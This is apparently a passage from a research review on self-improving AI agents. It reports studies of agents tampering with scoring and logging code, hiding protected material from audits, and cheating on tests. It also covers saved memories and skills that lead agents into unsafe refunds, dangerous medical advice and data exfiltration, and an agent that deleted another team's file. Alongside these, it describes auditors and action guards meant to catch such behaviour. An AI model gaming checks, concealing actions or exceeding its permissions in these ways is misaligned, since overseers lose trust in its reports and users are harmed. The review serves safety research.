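The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. A simple classifier that relied on the words in the code did little better than guessing, so those words alone don't reliably reveal tampering.

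Even good auditors often misdescribed what they found. In the harder test, Luna named the correct role for 40.2% of the tampering edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as errors. Wang and colleagues still chose Luna to audit real runs because it was much cheaper, at about $8 for the harder test compared with $244 for Sol.

### What the auditor found in real runs

The audit covered the main published runs of five systems. Four improve their own scaffolding or workflows: Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, AFlow and ADAS (in which a fixed meta agent writes new agents). The fifth, ScientistOne, is a research system whose agents edit the files for a task but not their own scaffolding. Luna examined one iteration at a time.

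| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Prominent role | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) | 0.3 |

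The last column gives averages over several runs. Wang and colleagues could not produce a figure for ADAS because its published files do not show which agent descended from which. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Several of AFlow's final agents had none, but its runs lasted at most 20 iterations, so findings had less time to build up.

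These edits could have persisted without the score favouring them. At 0.94 findings per iteration, an agent with five or six edits in its ancestry would carry about five findings by chance if nothing removed them.

Most of the findings behind the Hyperagents figure concern evaluation, but the agents could not change the official scoring in the main experiments. Many of these edits presumably affected the agents' own checks instead. Such edits could still mislead the proposer about what to fix, but they could not directly inflate the scores that determined which versions became parents.

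### Why the error rates do not carry over

It is tempting to correct the flagged percentages using Luna's results on planted edits, where it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The usual formula is

flagged share = true share × 0.749 + (1 − true share) × 0.063.

For ADAS, the flagged share is 0.846, and solving the equation gives a true share of 114%. This is impossible, so the two rates cannot both apply to whole iterations.

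One reason is that the rates apply to single edits, while an iteration may contain many. If an iteration has two tampering edits and Luna has an independent 74.9% chance of finding each, it will flag the iteration 94% of the time. False alarms also add up, so an iteration with 20 harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, would have a 73% chance of being flagged.

The true false-alarm rate could be higher than 6.3%, because that figure counts only flags on the harmless edits that Wang and colleagues planted and omits mistaken flags elsewhere in the same change. It could also be lower, because the planted edits closely resemble tampering and ordinary edits may be easier to clear. Luna's ability to find tampering outside the test is also uncertain, because real tampering may not look like what GPT-5.6 Sol writes. The test included no changes from ADAS or ScientistOne.

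Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but the percentages are Luna's uncorrected counts. They are best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look. Luna does not flag everything, since it passed more than 80% of AFlow's iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers confirm that some tampering is real, but how common it is remains unknown.

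### When the score is out of reach

The main defence is to keep the score where the agent cannot change it. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this while testing nine models as proposers, each with up to 20 rounds to improve the scaffolding around the same executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The proposers could read the answers to the search tasks, which helped them diagnose failures, but they could not edit the scoring code, the task lists or the count of rounds.

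A proposer could still misuse what it could read. Huang and colleagues checked for protected information reaching the executor, benchmark answers retrieved from the web, and attempts to hide such material from an automatic scan. An AI audit of every run found that one model, MiniMax M3, had hidden such material. The researchers scored the affected trials as zero, which gave the model a corrected score of 41.4 and placed it fifth.

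MiniMax M3 misused information but did not alter a score. Although the low count is encouraging, each model had only one run, and an auditor looking for concealment may miss the best-concealed cases.

Selection can even coincide with less gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent see one set of scores while it worked, but used hidden data to decide whether to keep each new version. They then tested the agents on writing faster programs for graphics processors, a kind of task not used in selection. They counted a program as reward hacking if it did well in an isolated speed test but failed to bring the expected gain in real model training. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 test cases) for the starting agent to 39% for a version from midway through the run and 32% (12 of 38) for the final one.

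Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which edits caused the drop. One possible cause is the evolved agent's reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the score. The loop also produced a patch for a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The patch repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair probably also raised the agent's score, so selecting for higher scores would favor this honest edit. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, the patch could count as tampering if the run's rules had forbidden agents to edit scoring code.

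For measurement and logging, premise 2 depends heavily on what the agent can edit. Selecting agents by score can favour tampering when the agent's own code produces the evidence for the score, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. There is much less reason to expect this when the score comes from hidden data and code that the agent cannot access.

### Whether a corrupted routine has misled an agent in a new domain

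None of these studies shows a tampered routine misleading an agent after being moved to a new domain. Zhang and colleagues may have moved such routines in Hyperagents, but no one checked. The agents they transferred to Olympiad grading came from the same kind of run in which Luna flagged most iterations, so some of the flagged edits may have moved too. If so, those edits did not stop the transferred agents from doing far better than fresh ones.

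The other near misses involve honest errors that stayed within one domain. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that searched for code projects on GitLab. After a task whose correct answer was "N/A", it saved a lesson to give that answer whenever no project had enough stars. The agent retrieved this lesson on three related tasks and answered "N/A" although suitable projects existed, failing all eight attempts at each. Every attempt succeeded with a later lesson explaining how to sort the projects and check their stars. The developers had changed two things about how the agent wrote lessons, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the improvement.

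In a controlled test, *StateWise* (2026) changed a single memory record in each of 150 cases. On one measure of task success, the agent scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with the record deleted. It did slightly worse still with a false record, which also led to unsafe actions. Deleting a corrupted record may therefore stop some of the harm without restoring the agent's performance, because the agent still lacks the information it needs.

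Self-evaluation can create false records without any edit to the code. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their own past work without access to correct answers. An agent can give a wrong solution a high grade and may then treat it as a good example in later tasks. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an error that survives an agent's own review. The agent tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

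To test for carryover, a researcher could give an agent with a known tampering edit a new task and keep a second log that the agent cannot change. If the two logs disagree, and the agent builds on the wrong version because it relied on its own log, the edit has misled it. Repeating the run with the edit repaired would confirm the cause. The result should depend on how general the edit is. Code that replaces every accuracy with 1.0 would corrupt the log in any domain that reports accuracy, whereas removing the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers affects only tests that rely on them.

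## Preferences and unsafe procedures carried by memories and skills

Premises 3 and 4 are that unintended features carry over to new tasks and change the agent's behaviour there consistently enough to count as a preference or an objective. Since September 2025, researchers have tested this by comparing how the same agent handles new tasks with and without a saved memory or skill. Most found that saved material can make an agent behave less safely, but only some of the changes look like preferences.

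### Memories that reward refunds and reassurance

Shao and colleagues built 40 test cases around the kind of memory that led their customer-service agent to hand out refunds. They made ten each for sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent's prompt included a memory of six earlier conversations, three successful and three not, followed by a new request. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to control their contents.

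In one service case, the memory recorded a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining company policy. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order and did not answer the question. In a medical case, earlier users had given low ratings to advice to go to hospital, because their symptoms turned out to be minor, and high ratings to reassurance. When a new user reported a bullet wound in the chest, the same model suggested rest, water and deep breathing.

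Without a memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With one, leading models did so in more than 60% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely by model and domain. In the run for which Shao and colleagues report each model's total, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe answers out of 40, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. Across all seven models, the rate was 90% in customer service and 31% in finance. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, and acknowledged in its explanation that such advice had earned poor ratings.

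This is strong evidence for premise 3, at least for memories that people write, because only the memory changed. The refunds and the reassurance also look like implicit preferences, since nobody specified them and the requests did not call for them. They are not evidence of a hidden objective, because the memory only gave Gemini a way to pursue a stated goal. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more, and Gemini gave this goal as its reason in both cases.

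Researchers could test how strong the preference is by telling the agent, during the new conversation, that refunds now earn low ratings. They could also keep the memory but remove the target score from the prompt. The target alone did not produce the behaviour, since agents without a memory had the same instructions, but the memory alone might not have produced it either.

### An agent that learned to give refunds

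Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Every ten rounds they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour stayed steady until round 60, when the share of unsafe answers jumped. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that it tended to issue refunds whatever the customer asked.

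The agent acquired the preference from its own experience, so this run is more relevant to self-written scaffolding than the 40 prepared cases. But it is a single run, in which language models played the customer and the evaluator. The prompt told the agent to put customer satisfaction first and showed it the success rate of each action, so people had designed much of the process that turned one well-rated refund into a general habit. The feedback may also have been unrealistic. In one evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues print, a sales agent gets high marks only if it lies about a drone's features.

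*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 36 types of risk in seven domains, attributes such failures to a gradual build-up of similar memories under biased feedback, not to isolated errors. In the refund run, one event seems to have been enough to cause the failure. This difference affects how often an inspector should check an agent, because one that passed a test at round 50 would have failed it at round 60.

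### The same cases with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tried adding a warning to the prompt. Averaging their results over the models gives these rates of unsafe answers:

| Domain | No memory | Memory | Memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
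| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The main result holds up well outside sales. In sales, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases even without a memory, while the original study found none. This difference is unexplained, so the sales cases are weak evidence about memory.

The models still varied widely. GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe answer in every service case once it had the memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any domain. The warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but made no difference in service. In the original study, a similar instruction to treat memories only as reference had reduced the average from 71.8% to 51.4%.

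Further training can also change how a model responds to the same memories. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, gave the test to six models before and after training them on tasks the models had generated. Five became less resistant. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, resisted in 61.0% of cases before training and 34.1% afterwards, but in 73.2% when another model had reviewed its training. The preference for refunds therefore depends on both the memories and the model's weights.

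### Ordinary experience and harmful requests

Memories can also affect safety even without bad advice or misleading ratings. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, save lessons from three rounds of work on 50 software problems. The lessons raised its success rate on those problems from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave the agent 160 requests to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the lessons and 54.4% with the lessons. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

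The lessons may not explain the whole drop in refusals, because the prompt changed too. The second version encouraged the agent to use its past successes to complete the current task, which could have reduced refusals by itself. A fair control would keep the new instructions and replace the lessons with unrelated text.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied the problem more systematically by giving seven models memories from harmless web or household tasks, then testing them on harmful requests in the same setting. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. The average across models went from 47.1% to 59.0% on one set of web tasks, from 48.8% to 52.2% on another, and from 22.5% to 30.2% on household tasks.

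To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. On the first set of web tasks, five models averaged 41.2% with no memory, 42.6% with the longer instructions and 53.4% with memory, so the content of the memories mattered. Retrieving more memories for each task made the agents even less safe.

The researchers then read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household failures, depending on the model, the memory had only helped the agent produce output in the right format. These are capability effects, because the agent was no more willing to cause harm than before. Most of the other cases involved procedures, such as how to open something and place an object inside. Zhao and colleagues call the underlying problem an execution bias, meaning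 that memories of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop.

When the agents also saved memories of refusing harmful requests, their unsafe behaviour rose much less, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. Saved experience can apparently make an agent more willing to act or more willing to refuse. This tendency could count as a weak implicit preference, but not a preference for harm, because the harmful goal came from the user's request.

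Liu and colleagues found a case in which an agent's changes to its own files made it safer. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave a file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten to four models and tried to hijack each model 30 times with instructions hidden in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1, and from 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10 for the others. The counts are small, but all four fell. One likely reason is that 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness.

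A workflow can weaken refusals without any saved advice. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, the workflow search system, to improve a coding agent on harmless programming problems. The winning workflow generated three solutions and chose one. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the agent had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing on each attempt, it would refuse all three 4.8% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain most of the drop. But a model's attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, and the step of choosing a solution probably contributed too. In one example, the agent picked the most complete of three malicious programs because that program followed the request most closely.

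### From an unsafe task to a new session

A skill can carry a harmful procedure into later sessions where nobody asks for it. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard setup. The agent saves the procedure as a skill. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs the script that sends out the settings.

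For an unsafe procedure to carry over to a later task, the agent must write it into a skill, retrieve that skill for the later task and then follow it. Mao and colleagues measured each step separately. They reset everything between tasks except the skill library, so that nothing else could carry the behaviour forward. They used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three blocks of malicious tasks with three blocks of related harmless tasks, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session.

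The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, using Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second judge). Agents whose skill libraries never changed caused almost no harm in the new session.

Where the process stopped depended on both the method and the agent. The method EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks on every agent. SkillOpt never led to harm in these tasks. On OpenClaw it wrote very general unsafe skills, but they caused no harm because the agent did not retrieve them. An unsafe file in a library is therefore poor evidence of unsafe behaviour until someone checks whether the agent uses it.

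The results give premise 3 solid support, with two limits. All four agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the 21 combinations provide little evidence about how other models would respond. The unsafe procedures also came from malicious requests, which makes the experiment closer to memory poisoning than to an agent that goes wrong by itself. When Mao and colleagues replaced these requests with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

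A few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm in a new session. In two of the combinations, harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting figure is surprisingly high given the 1.5% average in the other comparison, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update did not remove the unsafe steps.

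These skills are more accurately described as stored instructions than as capabilities, shortcuts, preferences or objectives. Sending out private settings does not help with the later task, so it is neither a useful capability nor a shortcut. It resembles a preference because the agent produces an outcome that the new user never requested, but an earlier user did request it, and the agent may only be following written steps.

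### Filtering skills before and after use

Mao and colleagues also built SafeEvolve, which reviews skills at two points. When an agent writes a skill, one model estimates its risk and marks any unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows them. It may not add text. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by

estimated usefulness − estimated risk,

and it retires a skill that has repeatedly preceded harmful outcomes. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks and rejects the repair if the skill has lost too much of its usefulness.

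The researchers compared both versions with other defences on OpenClaw, averaging over two skill-writing methods. The figures are for the new session:

| Defence | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness checks only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
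| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, an existing tool that audits an agent's setup using fixed rules, allowed harm in only one more task out of 150 and let the agent do much more useful work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter if someone later moved the skill library to an agent without other protection.

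Checking skills only for usefulness cut harm by more than half and raised the number of completed tasks, so many of the harmful skills must also have been poor skills. Skills that combine a useful workflow with one unsafe step are harder to deal with, because a usefulness score gives no reason to remove that step.

### Useful skills that also help with harmful requests

A skill can make an agent less safe even if none of its steps are unsafe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested harmless skills on five models and three benchmarks, which covered household tasks in a simulator, tasks using online services, and longer tasks on a computer. They paired each harmless request with a harmful one. In one example, an agent refused a request to microwave a mobile phone. When given general instructions for using appliances, the same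 agent recognized the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and turned the microwave on.

Skills raised accuracy on the harmless requests by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one prohibited action, by 10.3 points. This rate rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Expert-written skills raised it by a similar 12.7 points, so the problem does not depend on agents writing skills badly.

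Zhang and colleagues compared one model's individual attempts at harmful requests with and without skills. The model avoided prohibited actions on 151 requests when it had no skills, but took such an action on 50 of them when it had skills. Of the other 165 requests, where it had taken a prohibited action without skills, it avoided doing so on 11 with skills. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe attempts, the model did not achieve the harmful goal, so a test that recorded only completed harm would have missed them.

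These results are compatible with Mao and colleagues' control, in which harmless experience led to very little harm, because the new tasks in that control were harmless requests, while Zhang and colleagues used harmful ones. Together, the two experiments suggest that ordinary skills do not give an agent harmful aims of its own, but do make it more likely to act on a user's harmful aims.

### Which part of a skill makes the difference

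Zhang and colleagues next varied the text that accompanied the harmful requests. The average unsafe action rate was 53.4% with skills matched to the request, 43.4% with random skills from the same library, 39.1% with neutral text of the same length and 43.1% with no added text. Random skills had almost no effect on average, but they should have raised the rate if reading any set of instructions made an agent generally more inclined to act.

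They then took the matched skills apart, using Qwen3-30B. The figures are unsafe action rates:

| Text in the prompt | Household | Online services | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Whole skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skill without its steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Steps only | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Record of the original task | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

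Removing the steps eliminated the increase on two benchmarks and more than halved it on the third. It also shortened the skills, which may account for some of the change, but the earlier comparison with neutral text suggests that length is not the main cause.

The records of the original tasks did less damage than the skills based on them. Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern in coding, where general lessons helped more than full records. Turning experience into clear, reusable instructions seems to increase its effect on both harmless and harmful tasks.

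Selecting skills for better scores increased unsafe behavior further. Over 100 rounds, a language model revised the skills, and the system kept a revision only if it raised average performance on harmless tasks without reducing the share of those tasks completed in full. Harmful requests were not used in selection. Averaged over five models and two benchmarks, performance on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 points from the first version to the last, and the unsafe action rate rose by 4.9 points. Every final set of skills had a higher unsafe action rate than the set it started from. This is evidence for premise 2 as well as premise 3, because the increase was a side effect of choosing skills by their scores.

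These experiments are weak evidence for premise 4, because the agents moved toward whatever the user wanted, and only when the skill suited the request. The change is best described as greater ability or greater readiness to act, and the experiments do not fully separate the two. The microwave case involves readiness, since the agent had refused before. In other cases the agent may have been willing already but lacked a working procedure. Sorting the newly unsafe attempts by whether the agent had previously refused or failed would show how much each contributes.

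### Checking actions instead of skills

If the danger comes from combining a harmless skill with a harmful request, inspecting the skill will not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a guard that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. The guard is a language model that receives the user's request, up to 20 previous steps and the proposed action, but not the skill. If it blocks an action, the run ends.

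For the agent with skills, the guard reduced the unsafe action rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% with online services and from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer tasks. The guard also lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but the agent was still slightly more accurate than it had been with neither skills nor guard.

The guard also reduced the risk that skills added. On household tasks, for example, skills raised the unsafe action rate by 15.4 percentage points without the guard and by 5.3 with it. But the guarded agent with skills still took a prohibited action on 44% of harmful household requests. Many of these actions were unrelated to skills, since the rate was 38.7% for the guarded agent without them.

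A guard of this kind can compare a request to microwave a phone with the action that follows. Refunds are harder to judge, because each one may look reasonable and the problem may be visible only in how often the agent gives them.

### How far the behaviour travelled

Most of the new tasks were close to the old ones. Memories from customer-service, web and household tasks were each used in the same setting. Mao and colleagues' final tasks involved tools or file types that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, but required the same kinds of operation. Zhang and colleagues built and tested skills on separate requests, although some of the workflows may have overlapped. The coding agent's tasks changed more, from repairing software to requests for malicious programs, but both involved writing code.

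In an example that Shao and colleagues built by hand as an illustration, an agent reuses a saved tool in another domain. The agent writes a function to remove personal details from a business's customer records by looking for columns such as name and phone number. It later uses the function on medical records and leaves in age, postal code and hospital department, which together could identify a patient. The fault is a wrong assumption about which columns matter, which is closer to a shortcut than to a preference.

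None of these experiments tested for a hidden objective by blocking an agent's usual method. Shao and colleagues came closest in a small side experiment. They gave agents a memory of about 1,300 research plans, then set 30 tasks that required tools they had deliberately broken. Qwen3-Coder invented a result in 22 tasks with the memory and 19 without it, and GPT-4.1 did so in 21 and 18. Inventing a result is another way to appear to finish a task, but three extra cases per model could easily be chance. Both models invented results in at least 60% of tasks without the memory, so the saved plans did not cause most of this behaviour.

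## Telling habits in the scaffolding from habits in the model's weights

The models that invented results apparently had this habit before they read any saved plans. Premise 5 is that tests of the model alone would miss a preference carried by scaffolding. The main rival explanation is that the habit is in the weights and the model only records it in its saved notes. If so, deleting a note will achieve little, because the model will soon write another like it.

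Some earlier cases fit this explanation, including the LiveMath shortcut, which the same proposer model wrote for all three optimizers, and the household program's steps for cooling food. How plausible the explanation is depends on which habits training can put into a model's weights and whether those habits show up in unfamiliar tasks.

### Tool habits learned in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that behaviour that earned a reward becomes more likely. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. They then tested the models on other subjects. In physics, business, philosophy and biology, as in mathematics, the trained model took more turns with the tool, wrote less text and scored higher.

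Their final 7-billion-weight model averaged 53.2% on three tests of science and general reasoning. Without this training, the standard Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.7% with no tool and 38.7% with one, so adding the tool, a change to the scaffolding, lowered its average. The training may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its tool use, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from each.

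Experience with specific tools may transfer less well. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning on simulated apps, a model's internal representations of its tool calls were grouped mainly by app rather than by what the tools did. This left little structure for applying the experience to unfamiliar tools.

Bad habits can also carry over to new tasks. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before calling tools. When asked questions that required a tool it did not have, such as the current time in a particular village, the model made up a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases before training and 90.2% after. When the only available tool was irrelevant, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, such errors rose from 54.7% to 100% of cases.

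Training the model to call tools without first writing out its reasoning had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 34.8% to 41.4% when no tool was available. Training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised both rates. The scaffolding cannot explain these changes, because it stayed the same while the weights changed.

Trained models may also use real tools more than they need to. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models rewarded only for correct final answers made more tool calls on competition mathematics than the problems required, even by a generous estimate. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) penalized redundant calls, mainly on easier questions. Compared with a standard method, this cut tool calls by 18% to 25% and improved performance by 7% to 10%, so many of the calls had not been helping.

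A model can be biased in which tools it picks, as well as in how often it uses them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes an agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose tools whose names suggested efficiency even when their descriptions listed a higher cost. The agent could have had this bias before that training, since a model can learn from ordinary text to associate such names with speed.

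### A habit in the weights with a trigger in the prompt

Some learned habits depend on a particular piece of text in the prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In one version, they put the meaningless tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" before every factual question. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems from a different benchmark. The agent ran a web search on 40.1% of these problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

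This habit would be easy to miss in an ordinary test. The agent could usually ignore the search results and solve the problem anyway, so its accuracy was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%).

The association formed only for a tool that the agent had learned to use well. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. Attaching tags that suggested Python to the mathematics problems did not produce a similar rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having a second model judge each tool call and penalizing the unnecessary ones.

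An agent's scaffolding supplies much of its prompt, so it can easily contain a trigger of this kind. One of the triggers in the experiment was an ordinary instruction to put the final answer between two tags. An auditor who deleted that line would see the needless searches stop and might wrongly conclude that the scaffolding had taught the agent to search.

### Cheating learned in training

Specification gaming in the weights can also spread beyond the task where the model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one Python file and its test in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, while a separate check, which the models never saw, recorded whether the answer was right.

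Two of eight models learned to cheat from this flawed reward alone. The researchers also trained models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning, and about 1.2% of these happened to contain cheating. Several models that had resisted the flawed reward then learned to exploit it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, that model's cheating rate stayed near zero.

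They then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated was:

| Model | Before training | After both stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, reached 17%. The method of cheating also changed. The first stage of training had included examples of rewriting the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. This change of method resembles the flexibility that a hidden objective requires, but both tasks involve code and tests, and nobody blocked one method to see whether the model would switch to another.

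*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a wider spread. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models practised finding loopholes in historical regulations. The best version then found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes planted in fictional and artificial rules than models trained directly on those rules. Because this is the best of several versions, it overstates the typical result.

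There is also evidence that cheating can lead to more serious misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which they also cite, reports that training mostly on deliberately chosen examples of cheating on harmless tasks also led to misaligned behaviour. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), describes a similar finding by Anthropic in August 2026.

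The spread has limits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks all scored 0% on the main test of misalignment and showed some misaligned behaviour only on subtler tests of deception.

### Following the grader

Some trained models go beyond particular tricks and act on whatever they believe the scoring process rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while the model's developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents implied the opposite. The measure is

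grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them.

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader, and a large negative gap means it follows the developer. In a training run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap averaged 33 points in the original model and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat.

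In one test outside this experiment, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". The disposition was in the weights, but its effect depended on a few words in the prompt.

This matters for evolved scaffolding because some of it, including Li and colleagues', contains advice to find out what the scoring program rewards. That advice could be harmless with one model and encourage cheating in another. The effect may be weaker than these results suggest, since Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights partly because models can distrust claims in a prompt.

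### How much current models cheat

The newest models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

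OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Rates for Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

These differences probably come largely from the weights, but the scaffolding could contribute. Gray Swan does not state on the tracker's main page whether all 20 models ran in the same scaffolding. Even identical scaffolding could contribute to the differences, because a tool or instruction may suit one model better than another.

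Measured cheating rates also depend on how testers detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds because the model it uses to spot cheating can miss cases.

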